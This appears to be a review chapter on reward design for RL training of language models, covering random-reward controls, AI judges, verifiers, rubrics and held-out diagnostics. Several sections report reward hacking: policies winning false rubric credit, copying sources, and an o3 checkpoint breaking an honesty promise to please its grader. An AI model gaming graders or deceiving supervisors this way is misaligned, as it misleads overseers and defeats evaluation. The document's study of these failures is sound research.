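A higher score on a benchmark with correct reference answers doesn't show that the policy learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with increasingly poor substitutes. The most extreme substitute gave each answer a 50% chance of a reward, regardless of its content. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved with every type of reward, including the random one.

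| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards improved the model's accuracy partly because they made it write Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct more often than the rest, even though it couldn't run the code. Training on random rewards raised that share to more than 90%. Shao and colleagues got much of the same improvement without any training by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

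It is less clear how random rewards strengthened the habit, since rewards and penalties should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues show that GRPO's clipping rule can bias the updates towards behaviour the model already tends to produce. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably produced gains.

Others suspect that the model had seen the test. A study by Wu and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can also help without such contamination.

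Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little from the poor rewards or became worse, so Shao and colleagues advise researchers to test new rewards on several model families. That may not be enough, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that random rewards improved some intermediate versions of OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. In one set of 16 runs, a version that started at 13.5% gained an average of 13.7 points, and the best run reached 57.0%. An earlier version, trained on the same answers and random rewards, gained only 2.9 points on average.

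An experiment on a new reward therefore needs a control in which the same policy trains for the same number of steps on random rewards, preferably over several runs because results vary widely. Without this control, a reader of Shao and colleagues' experiment would credit the answer key with all 29.1 points, when it added only 7.7 to the gain from random rewards. The results also depend on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the answer key had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

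### Can a judge replace the answer key?

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a judge built by their company, FuturixAI, and included a random-reward control. The judge, based on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, reads a problem and an answer and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. It writes no reasoning and is not given the reference answer. The researchers asked the question with the two options in both orders and averaged the results.

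They then calibrated the probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 would really be correct. For a raw probability p, the reward was

sigmoid(1.036 × log[p / (1 − p)] − 0.556)

which turns a raw 0.80 into 0.71. They fitted the two constants to 1,024 labelled answers that other models had written to mathematics problems, so the method still needed some answers of known correctness.

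Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. They used the Dr. GRPO variant, which preserves the size of the differences between scores. For comparison, they included an ordinary "softmax" judge. It used the same underlying Qwen model, question and calibration procedure, but took its probabilities from the model's next-token predictions instead of a specially trained output layer.

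| Reward | MATH-500 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2 | – |
| Random | 72.8 | +0.65 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5 | +3.35 |
| FuturixAI's calibrated judge | 76.8 | +4.65 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | +4.75 |

The calibrated judge nearly matched the answer key. Training alone is unlikely to explain this result, because random rewards produced only a small gain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between judge and key runs from −1.75 to +1.50 points, so either could still have a modest advantage.

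The benefit of the special output layer is less certain. On the policy's own answers, the calibrated judge had about half the calibration error of the softmax judge (0.074 against 0.141), but the 1.3-point difference between the two trained policies was within the noise. Each reward had only one training run, and both judges were about 15 times the size of the policy. The experiment is good evidence that a strong judge can teach a small model mathematics without an answer key, but weaker evidence that developers should buy or build this particular judge.

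An answer key gives no signal when every attempt at a problem fails, so judges might help most on hard problems. The starting policy failed all eight attempts at 823 of the training problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore asked their judge to find the first wrong step in each answer and gave partial credit for the steps before it. They trained new policies for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts.

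On MATH-500, the policy trained with the judge alone reached 74.1%, and the one trained with the answer key alone reached 75.3%. A policy trained with the key for correct answers and the judge's partial credit for wrong ones reached 75.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the judge-trained policy may have scored lower because the judge had become overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% were correct. Training with the judge alone also took about 13.5 minutes per step, compared with 4 minutes for the key alone and 8 for the combination.

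The judge was even less reliable on code. Of the programs it gave a probability above 0.9 of being correct, only 74% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge reading the code without running it, so it can miss an unusual input that makes the program fail. This makes a test suite hard to replace, even though it doesn't cover every case either.

### Verifiers that compare answers in words

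Many questions have a correct answer that a simple rule cannot recognise. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, examined real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. In a collection covering subjects such as medicine, law and economics, the share was 45.4%.

Their solution was a learned verifier, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the last step of the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. This is easier than judging the answer without a reference, because the verifier only has to compare meanings, not solve the problem.

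To build a small verifier, Su and colleagues trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce the large model's verdicts on 160,000 of the policy's answers. The small verifier resembles a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels, except that each label records whether an answer matches a reference rather than which of two answers is better. Because the policy changed as it trained, the small verifier learned from more varied answers than a single version of the policy would have produced.

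They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each source of reward, using an algorithm similar to GRPO.

| Reward | School maths (%) | College subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| 72B verifier | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| 7B learned verifier | 63.0 | 28.1 |

The small verifier did about as well as the model it had learned from. These runs used 30,000 training problems per dataset. In another experiment with 100,000, the policy trained with the small verifier reached 65.0% and 35.0%, while the policy trained with the rule fell to 51.7% and 16.9%.

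However, the rule was a weak baseline. It only checked whether the policy's answer contained the reference text, and the mathematics references averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level. The evaluation also favoured the learned verifier, because the 72-billion-parameter model that supplied the verifier's training labels also marked the test answers. That model's marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which makes a large distortion less likely, but some answers could still have misled both models.

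A learned verifier can be exploited like any other learned scorer. Gupta and Joshi report that simple text patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases. In one training run against a fine-tuned verifier, the reward diverged from true accuracy at around step 450. Some developers check answers with a rule first and send only the rejected ones to the verifier. This saves computation but offers little protection against hacking, because a nonsensical answer fails the rule and goes to the verifier anyway.

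All these methods need a reference answer, or at least a fact about whether the answer is right. In *What is RLVR?*, an online book about verifiable rewards, Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable". Two good condolence letters may share almost no sentences, so comparing a letter with a good example would reveal little about the letter's quality. A program can confirm that a letter is under 200 words and mentions the right name, but whether it is kind or clumsy is a matter of judgement.

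## Can a judge's opinion be broken into separate checks?

A developer can bring a judge's opinion closer to a verifiable reward by writing a rubric, a list of separate criteria, for each prompt. A judge marks the answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into a reward. In the main comparisons, training on rubric rewards produced better policies than training on the same judge's overall scores. But each mark is still a judge's opinion, and policies have learned to meet the criteria with answers that are worse overall.

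### One letter, four criteria

Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter of under 200 words to Maria, a colleague whose father taught her to sail. The table shows an invented rubric and a judge's marks for two letters.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls something particular about her father | 4 | Yes | No |
| Does not play down her loss | 3 | No | Yes |
| Offers specific help | 2 | Yes | Yes |
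| Is under 200 words | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

reward = Σ (weight × mark) / Σ weight, where each mark is 1 or 0

Letter A mentions the sailing but adds that at least he had a long life. Letter B is tactful but could have gone to anyone. A judge asked for a single preference might choose A, and the label would record only that choice. A reward model fitted to many such labels could learn to favour the tactless remark along with the mention of sailing. The rubric shows that each letter has a different fault. If the developer decides that tact matters more and raises its weight from 3 to 5, B wins by 0.67 to 0.58, without new labels or refitting.

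*Open Rubric System* (2026) criticises fitted reward models for compressing different preferences into one number. A weighted sum does this too, because GRPO receives only the 0.7. The policy can still learn from that score, since a letter that mentions the sailing and leaves out the remark would score 1.0. The separate marks mainly help the judge, which gets narrower questions, and the developer, who can see why an answer got its score.

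### Rubrics against an overall rating

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) tested this method on medicine and science. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each of about 40,000 prompts, based on a reference answer. The rubrics had seven or eight criteria on average. The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the explicit version, the judge marked each criterion and the formula above gave the reward. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

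The implicit version did best. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy trained on the same judge's ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. The GPQA result is more independent, because GPT-4o-mini, the judge used in training, also marked the HealthBench answers. The most successful method therefore gave the judge the criteria and let it weigh them itself, rather than breaking its opinion into separate checks.

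Much of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

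A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone. Applying the same general criteria, such as conciseness, to every prompt did worse than writing rubrics for each prompt. In a further test, removing the rubric weights raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

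Rubrics also made the choice of judge matter less. Across judges of different sizes, policies trained with rubrics scored 25.0–27.9%, compared with 22.0–25.4% for those trained on plain ratings. But none of the baselines was a fitted reward model, so these results only show that rubrics improve direct judging.

### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) included fitted reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They started with 130,000 real user instructions. For each one, they gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answers of varying quality from four smaller models. Qwen listed the ways an answer could fail and turned these failures into weighted yes-or-no questions.

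The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist question, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per question. Where a program could check a requirement, they averaged its result with the judge's. They labeled the answer with the higher weighted total as preferred and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. The checklist was therefore used to make preference labels, as were the reward models in the comparison.

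The first three benchmarks in the table test whether answers meet stated requirements. The other two use general requests and compare the answers with another model's. All figures are percentages.

| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
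| ArmoRM reward model, 8B | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, overall score | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge, four fixed qualities | 71.5 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| 72B judge and programs, checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist improved the policy on all five benchmarks, but Skywork's model did better on both tests of general requests. The checklist's clearest advantage was over the same judge's overall scores, which it beat on every benchmark. A request to translate a greeting into Spanish suggests why. The judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments from several languages, but with a checklist it gave them 95.2 and 0. The program for that prompt passed both, so it could not have distinguished them on its own.

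Checklist quality also mattered. When the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the questions from the instruction alone, without seeing flawed answers, the policy reached 72.8 on FollowBench instead of 75.3 and fell slightly below its starting point on IFEval.

The experiment can't show that checklists beat models fitted to preference labels in general, although the paper's title suggests this. Both reward models were off-the-shelf, and their labels came from a mixture of sources. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 81,973 training pairs for the Skywork models. People labelled 17% of them, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and ArmoRM, the second reward model in the table, labelled the other 73%. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), ArmoRM's largest source of ratings was a dataset of 240,000 examples labelled by GPT-4,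 though ArmoRM also learned from human ratings.

On some benchmarks, the checklist beat two models fitted mostly or partly to AI labels. Neither model had learned from the 72-billion-parameter judge or from this policy's answers. A fairer test would fit a reward model to the checklist's own labels and see whether the results got worse. This is worth trying because marking the answers took about 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training the policy took 3. Using 5 scores per question instead of 25 cut the marking to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

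### Fitting a reward model to yes-or-no principles

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA combined the two approaches in *RLBFF* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. They started with about 40,000 prompts, each with two answers. Human annotators had written up to three comments on each answer. DeepSeek-V3 turned each comment into principles that an answer either meets or doesn't. For example, a comment that some code works but lacks explanatory notes becomes "correctness: yes" and "includes comments: no".

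The model had to quote the words that supported each principle, because otherwise it often invented principles. The researchers discarded principles that an answer met only partially and kept those on which the annotators' comments agreed. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 33,000 distinct judgements. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict matched the extracted one 88.9% of the time.

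Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to read a prompt, an answer and a principle and predict "Yes" or "No". The reward is

reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is 2.2. At 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.4. Each score takes under a tenth of a second, so this fitted reward model runs at the usual speed, but a developer can change what it rewards by changing the principle.

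The new model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better of two answers. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to preferences over the same prompts and answers scored 78.5% and 68.9%. Part of that lead came from telling the new model which principle mattered for each kind of test question. When the researchers always gave it "accuracy of information", it scored 81.9% and 70.9%, cutting its JudgeBench lead to 2 points.

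They also trained a generative version, which takes more than 10 seconds per task. Using it as the reward raised Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2 from 44.0% to 55.6%. But they did not train a policy with the fast version or the Bradley–Terry model, so the effect of the principles on a policy, rather than on a benchmark score, is untested. The principles came from people's comments, which contain more information than a preference label. An AI judge's unprompted criticisms might not work as well.

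### The marks are still opinions

Some researchers describe rubrics as extending verifiable rewards to open-ended tasks. Gunjal and colleagues point out that their formula for rubric rewards becomes an ordinary verifiable reward if the only criterion is a match with a known answer. In a rubric, however, a language model usually decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and its reliability depends on the criterion.

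In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which covers software specifications, a single AI judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, about as often as two reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). Subjective criteria are harder. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on questions about culture. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the level among people on a checkable rubric, but only 58% and 66% on two subjective ones. Rewriting a vague criterion may not help much, because *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer wording made judges agree more with one another but not with humans. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which 18 judges had balanced accuracy between 56% and 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where guessing would get 50%.

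These differences carry over into training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics with five different judges. The resulting policies scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on HealthBench, up from 25.7% before training, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. Some judges also encouraged long answers. When the researchers capped answers at about 4,000 characters, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge hit the limit on 97% of its answers and scored lower than the untrained model. A length penalty fixed most of this problem for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini and slightly raised its score.

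The policy also learns to get criteria marked as met when it hasn't met them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

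| Judge used in training | Newly credited criteria rejected, medicine | Newly credited criteria rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of what the medical policy appeared to be learning from the weak judge by the end was therefore false credit. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had fallen by a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

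Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted content that was on topic but didn't make the required point. In the condolence example, a lenient judge might accept "let me know if you need anything" as an offer of specific help. A policy can then learn to put the phrase in every letter.

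*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to give a judge a known bias by adding a bonus for one feature of the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that in eight such tests, policies began exploiting six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to find biases that were less closely tied to the task.

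### High marks for a worse answer

Even a judge that marks every criterion correctly can reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. Viswanathan and colleagues saw this in early runs, when policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. They added one requirement to every checklist: the answer must address the request directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone.

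Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same problem in the medical policy trained with the strong judge. They asked the panel of three models to compare its answers with those of the starting model, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The panel also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7.

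| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics' contents are a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% concerned errors or things to leave out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that criteria about mistakes made no difference.

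Mahmoud and colleagues did not rewrite the rubrics to test this explanation or have people compare the answers. The panel's overall preferences could also be biased, for example against long answers. Still, a drop of nearly a point in factual correctness is hard to attribute to taste, especially in medicine.

### Making a rubric harder to exploit

A rubric is easy to exploit partly because it stays the same. If "well organised" appears in hundreds of rubrics, a policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary can earn that credit each time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from each rubric at every training step. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them fairly.

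They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then checked the results on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much. When training kept all the criteria, the score GPT-4o-mini gave on hard medical prompts climbed to 72%, while the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropping half the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points and raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. In medicine, the average rose only from 28.2% to 30.1%.

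Randomly removing criteria, or dropout, works less well when several criteria reward nearly the same thing. If two criteria both reward a summary and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that grouping similar criteria and removing them together improved the results further. But dropout made little difference to the best score a policy reached, and it can't add missing criteria.

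Stopping training in time would avoid some of the decline, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose when to stop without a stronger judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the log-probabilities it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. Because the panel used the same rubric, this method can show when a policy has stopped getting better at meeting the criteria, but not whether the criteria themselves are making the answers worse.

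## Should judge labels be kept for measurement only?

In most of the experiments where training made answers worse, the reward kept rising, and the researchers found the damage using a judge that had no part in training. This is the main argument for using AI-judge labels only for measurement. It is a good reason to keep at least one judge out of training, but a weaker reason to keep every judge out, because a policy doesn't learn a quality that nothing rewards.

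### Why a training score stops being evidence

Training on a judge's labels rewards the judge's mistakes along with its sound verdicts. A rising score may therefore mean that the policy is giving better answers or that it is exploiting those mistakes more, and we can't tell which from the score alone. A judge kept out of training also makes mistakes, but the policy has had no chance to learn them from its rewards.

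The training judge's score and the gold-standard judge's score can move in opposite directions. In one of Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing runs, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold-standard judge's rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales aren't comparable, but a developer who had only the training judge's ratings would have kept the later and apparently worse version.

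*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows how a sensible reward can have this effect. The researchers trained models to answer questions from source documents and rewarded faithfulness, meaning that the sources support the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. Exact match measures how many of the expected facts appear in the answer.

| Training | Faithfulness reward | Copied text (%) | Exact match (%) |
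|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 41.8 |

Copied text is faithful by definition, even when it doesn't answer the question. The drift penalty prevented most of the extra copying, but exact match still fell. A Llama policy got a high reward another way, by filling its answers with empty sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward was 99.8, with an exact match of 0.5%.

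*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (2026) describes the same behaviour in models trained on easily computed proxies for judges' criteria. The models learned to copy their sources, and policies from the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21 accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, compared with 0.51 for the base model. A judge of faithfulness would still have rated the copied text highly, so a diagnostic has to measure something the reward doesn't.

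### What a held-out check involves

Suppose a developer trains a policy on mathematics and code, using rewards computed by programs, and wants to know whether its ordinary writing is getting worse. Every hundred training steps, the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current policy. The checkpoint and the starting model both answer the same 500 everyday requests, none of which are used in training. A judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, without being told which model wrote which. If the checkpoint's win rate falls steadily below 50%, something is wrong. Twenty checkpoints need 20,000 judge calls, which would cost $40 at an illustrative price of $0.002 each.

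The win rate can also rise without the answers getting better. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google's guidance that judges may favour longer answers and give too much weight to grammar or formatting. The developer should therefore record the length of the answers, the number of headings and lists, and how often answers open with the same words. If the checkpoint wins only when its answer is longer, its lead probably reflects the judge's preference for longer answers.

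People should then read some of the answers. If 5% of them share a fault, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one faulty answer. If only 1% do, the chance is 39%, so it also makes sense to read the answers whose scores rose most and those on which judges disagree. Researchers discovered by reading answers that a Llama policy's answers were misleading their gold-standard judge.

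The wording of the judge's question can matter as much as the choice of judge. On individual criteria, the models in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with one another. The panel preferred the trained medical policy to its starting model when it used the rubric, but reversed that preference when the rubric was removed. The starting model also won the comparisons without a rubric in the other three main runs. The best trained policy, in science, won 37.6% of these comparisons. If the panel had used only the rubric, the researchers would have concluded that training with the strong judge worked.

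### How independent is a second judge?

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two judges overlooks 20% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of bad answers get past both. If they overlook the same answers, 20% still get through.

Two models from the same family are likely to share many mistakes, because they usually have similar designs and learned from much of the same text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, in which a judge favours a model that learned from the judge or a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two small base models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the fine-tuned copies.

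For any two judges, Li and colleagues calculated how much each one favoured its own student:

excess = (own judge's win rate − average of the two judges' win rates) / average of the two judges' win rates

The leakage score is this excess averaged over the two students. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, each student's average win rate is 50%. The leakage score is then 20%, because 60% is a fifth higher than 50%. The table gives the scores averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

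| The two judges | Mistral-7B students (%) | Qwen-2.5-14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The highest score was 27.9%, which the formula would give if each judge gave its own student about 64% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 36%. But GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no effect, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which judges are used.

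In further tests, the bias grew with the share of training answers written by the related model and with the closeness of the relationship. A judge from the same family should therefore be less biased than using the same model for both roles, but more biased than an unrelated judge. These student models learned from the large models' answers, whereas a policy trained on a model's preference labels might pick up that model's preferences differently, so the bias could be larger or smaller.

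Garg (2026) found in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. But two related judges can overlook the same fault even if neither favours the other's writing.

Even judges from different companies can share blind spots. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave in training about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals that it had known before, none of which had appeared in training. It still knew most of them, because it got 94% of the refused capitals right when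 the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

Adding judges did not solve the problem. Four judges from four labs shared most of their errors. When one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 training answers, and the two models trained on that vote gave up 85% and 95% of the capitals.

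The loss also didn't show in the overall figures. Per 100 new questions, models trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they had known, while equally abstention-prone models trained with random rejections withheld 26.6. Yue and Vance found the difference by checking each kind of question separately against known answers. Diagnostics should also be broken down by kind of question, and where an answer key exists, it is better independent evidence than another judge.

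### Policies that learn what graders want

Keeping a judge out of training prevents the policy from learning that judge's particular mistakes through the reward, but the policy can still learn a general habit of working out what a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

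Seeking the grader's approval is hard to detect because a policy that does so behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the policy's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

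| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion (%) | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40 | 24 |
| Later | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The later checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make the model mostly keep its promise when it believed that the grader wanted honesty.

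Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences about coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, across 14 coding evaluations. Later checkpoints again tended to follow the grader's preferences more. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, behaviour changed much less over the run. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints had just become better at learning from the documents.

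A policy can learn to anticipate either a judge or a test suite, so replacing a fitted reward model with a program would not necessarily prevent this behavior. The documents in the honesty experiment described a grader for verifiable rewards. In one example the researchers selected, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint followed the grader. The study didn't compare learned and programmed rewards, so it is unclear which encourages the behavior more.

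It also weakens the case for diagnostics, because Højmark and colleagues count evaluation judges and monitors as graders too. A policy that recognises a prompt as a test may do well with a held-out judge for the same reason it did well in training. In some of the researchers' tests, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code in the users' preferred style. Diagnostic prompts should therefore look as much like ordinary use as possible.

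### Choosing a checkpoint is also optimisation

A developer who measures 20 checkpoints with an AI judge will usually keep the one with the best score, so the judge's labels help select the policy as well as measure it.

Suppose all 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. The highest score will then be 1.87 standard deviations too high on average. With 500 prompts and no ties, a win rate near 50% has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so the highest-scoring checkpoint would appear to win about 54.2% of comparisons with an equally good starting model. Neighbouring checkpoints write similar answers, so their errors are partly correlated and the real inflation should be smaller.

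Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this inflation but not the judge's bias. If the judge favors long answers, the developer may pick the wordiest checkpoint, which will still lead on the new prompts.

Still, selection optimizes against the judge much less than training does. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints transfers at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information from the judge to the final policy. A pass-or-fail reward can transfer up to one bit per answer, and a long training run scores millions of answers. The danger from selection grows if the developer uses the same judge and prompts to choose the data and settings for hundreds of runs.

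*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to control the random errors. The paper deals with robots and self-driving cars, where a policy repeatedly collects experience, retrains on it, and replaces its predecessor if a judge rates it higher. In the paper's method, SealedLoop, a sealed judge makes that decision, using data and test conditions that stay hidden from the training process.

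The method runs the old and new policies under the same conditions, one condition at a time, and updates a confidence interval for the average difference after each. It accepts the new policy once the whole interval is above zero and rejects it once the whole interval is below. If the testing budget runs out first, the old policy stays. The interval accounts for repeated checks, so the chance of accepting a policy that is no better is at most 5% per round. Over 20 rounds, this allows at most one wrong acceptance on average.

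In driving tests where Huang and colleagues knew whether the new policy was better, the method accepted 11 of 12 improvements and none of the 59 policies that had become worse. They also ran a full training loop twice, starting from a driving score of 0.638. The score rose to 0.649 when the loop used its own learned judge to choose what to keep, and to 0.674 when it used the sealed judge.

The sealed judge in these driving tests was a rule-based score. With a language model as the judge, the same procedure would limit errors from chance but not from bias. Test conditions also mattered, since even a perfectly accurate judge given only the loop's own data would still have kept 8 of 15 policies that did worse in a city they had never trained on.

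### What a policy doesn't learn from measurement

Keeping every judge out of the reward has a drawback. A diagnostic may show that a policy trained on mathematics writes clumsy condolence letters, but it won't make them kinder. Neither will stopping training earlier or protecting the starting policy's style, as CALIF does.

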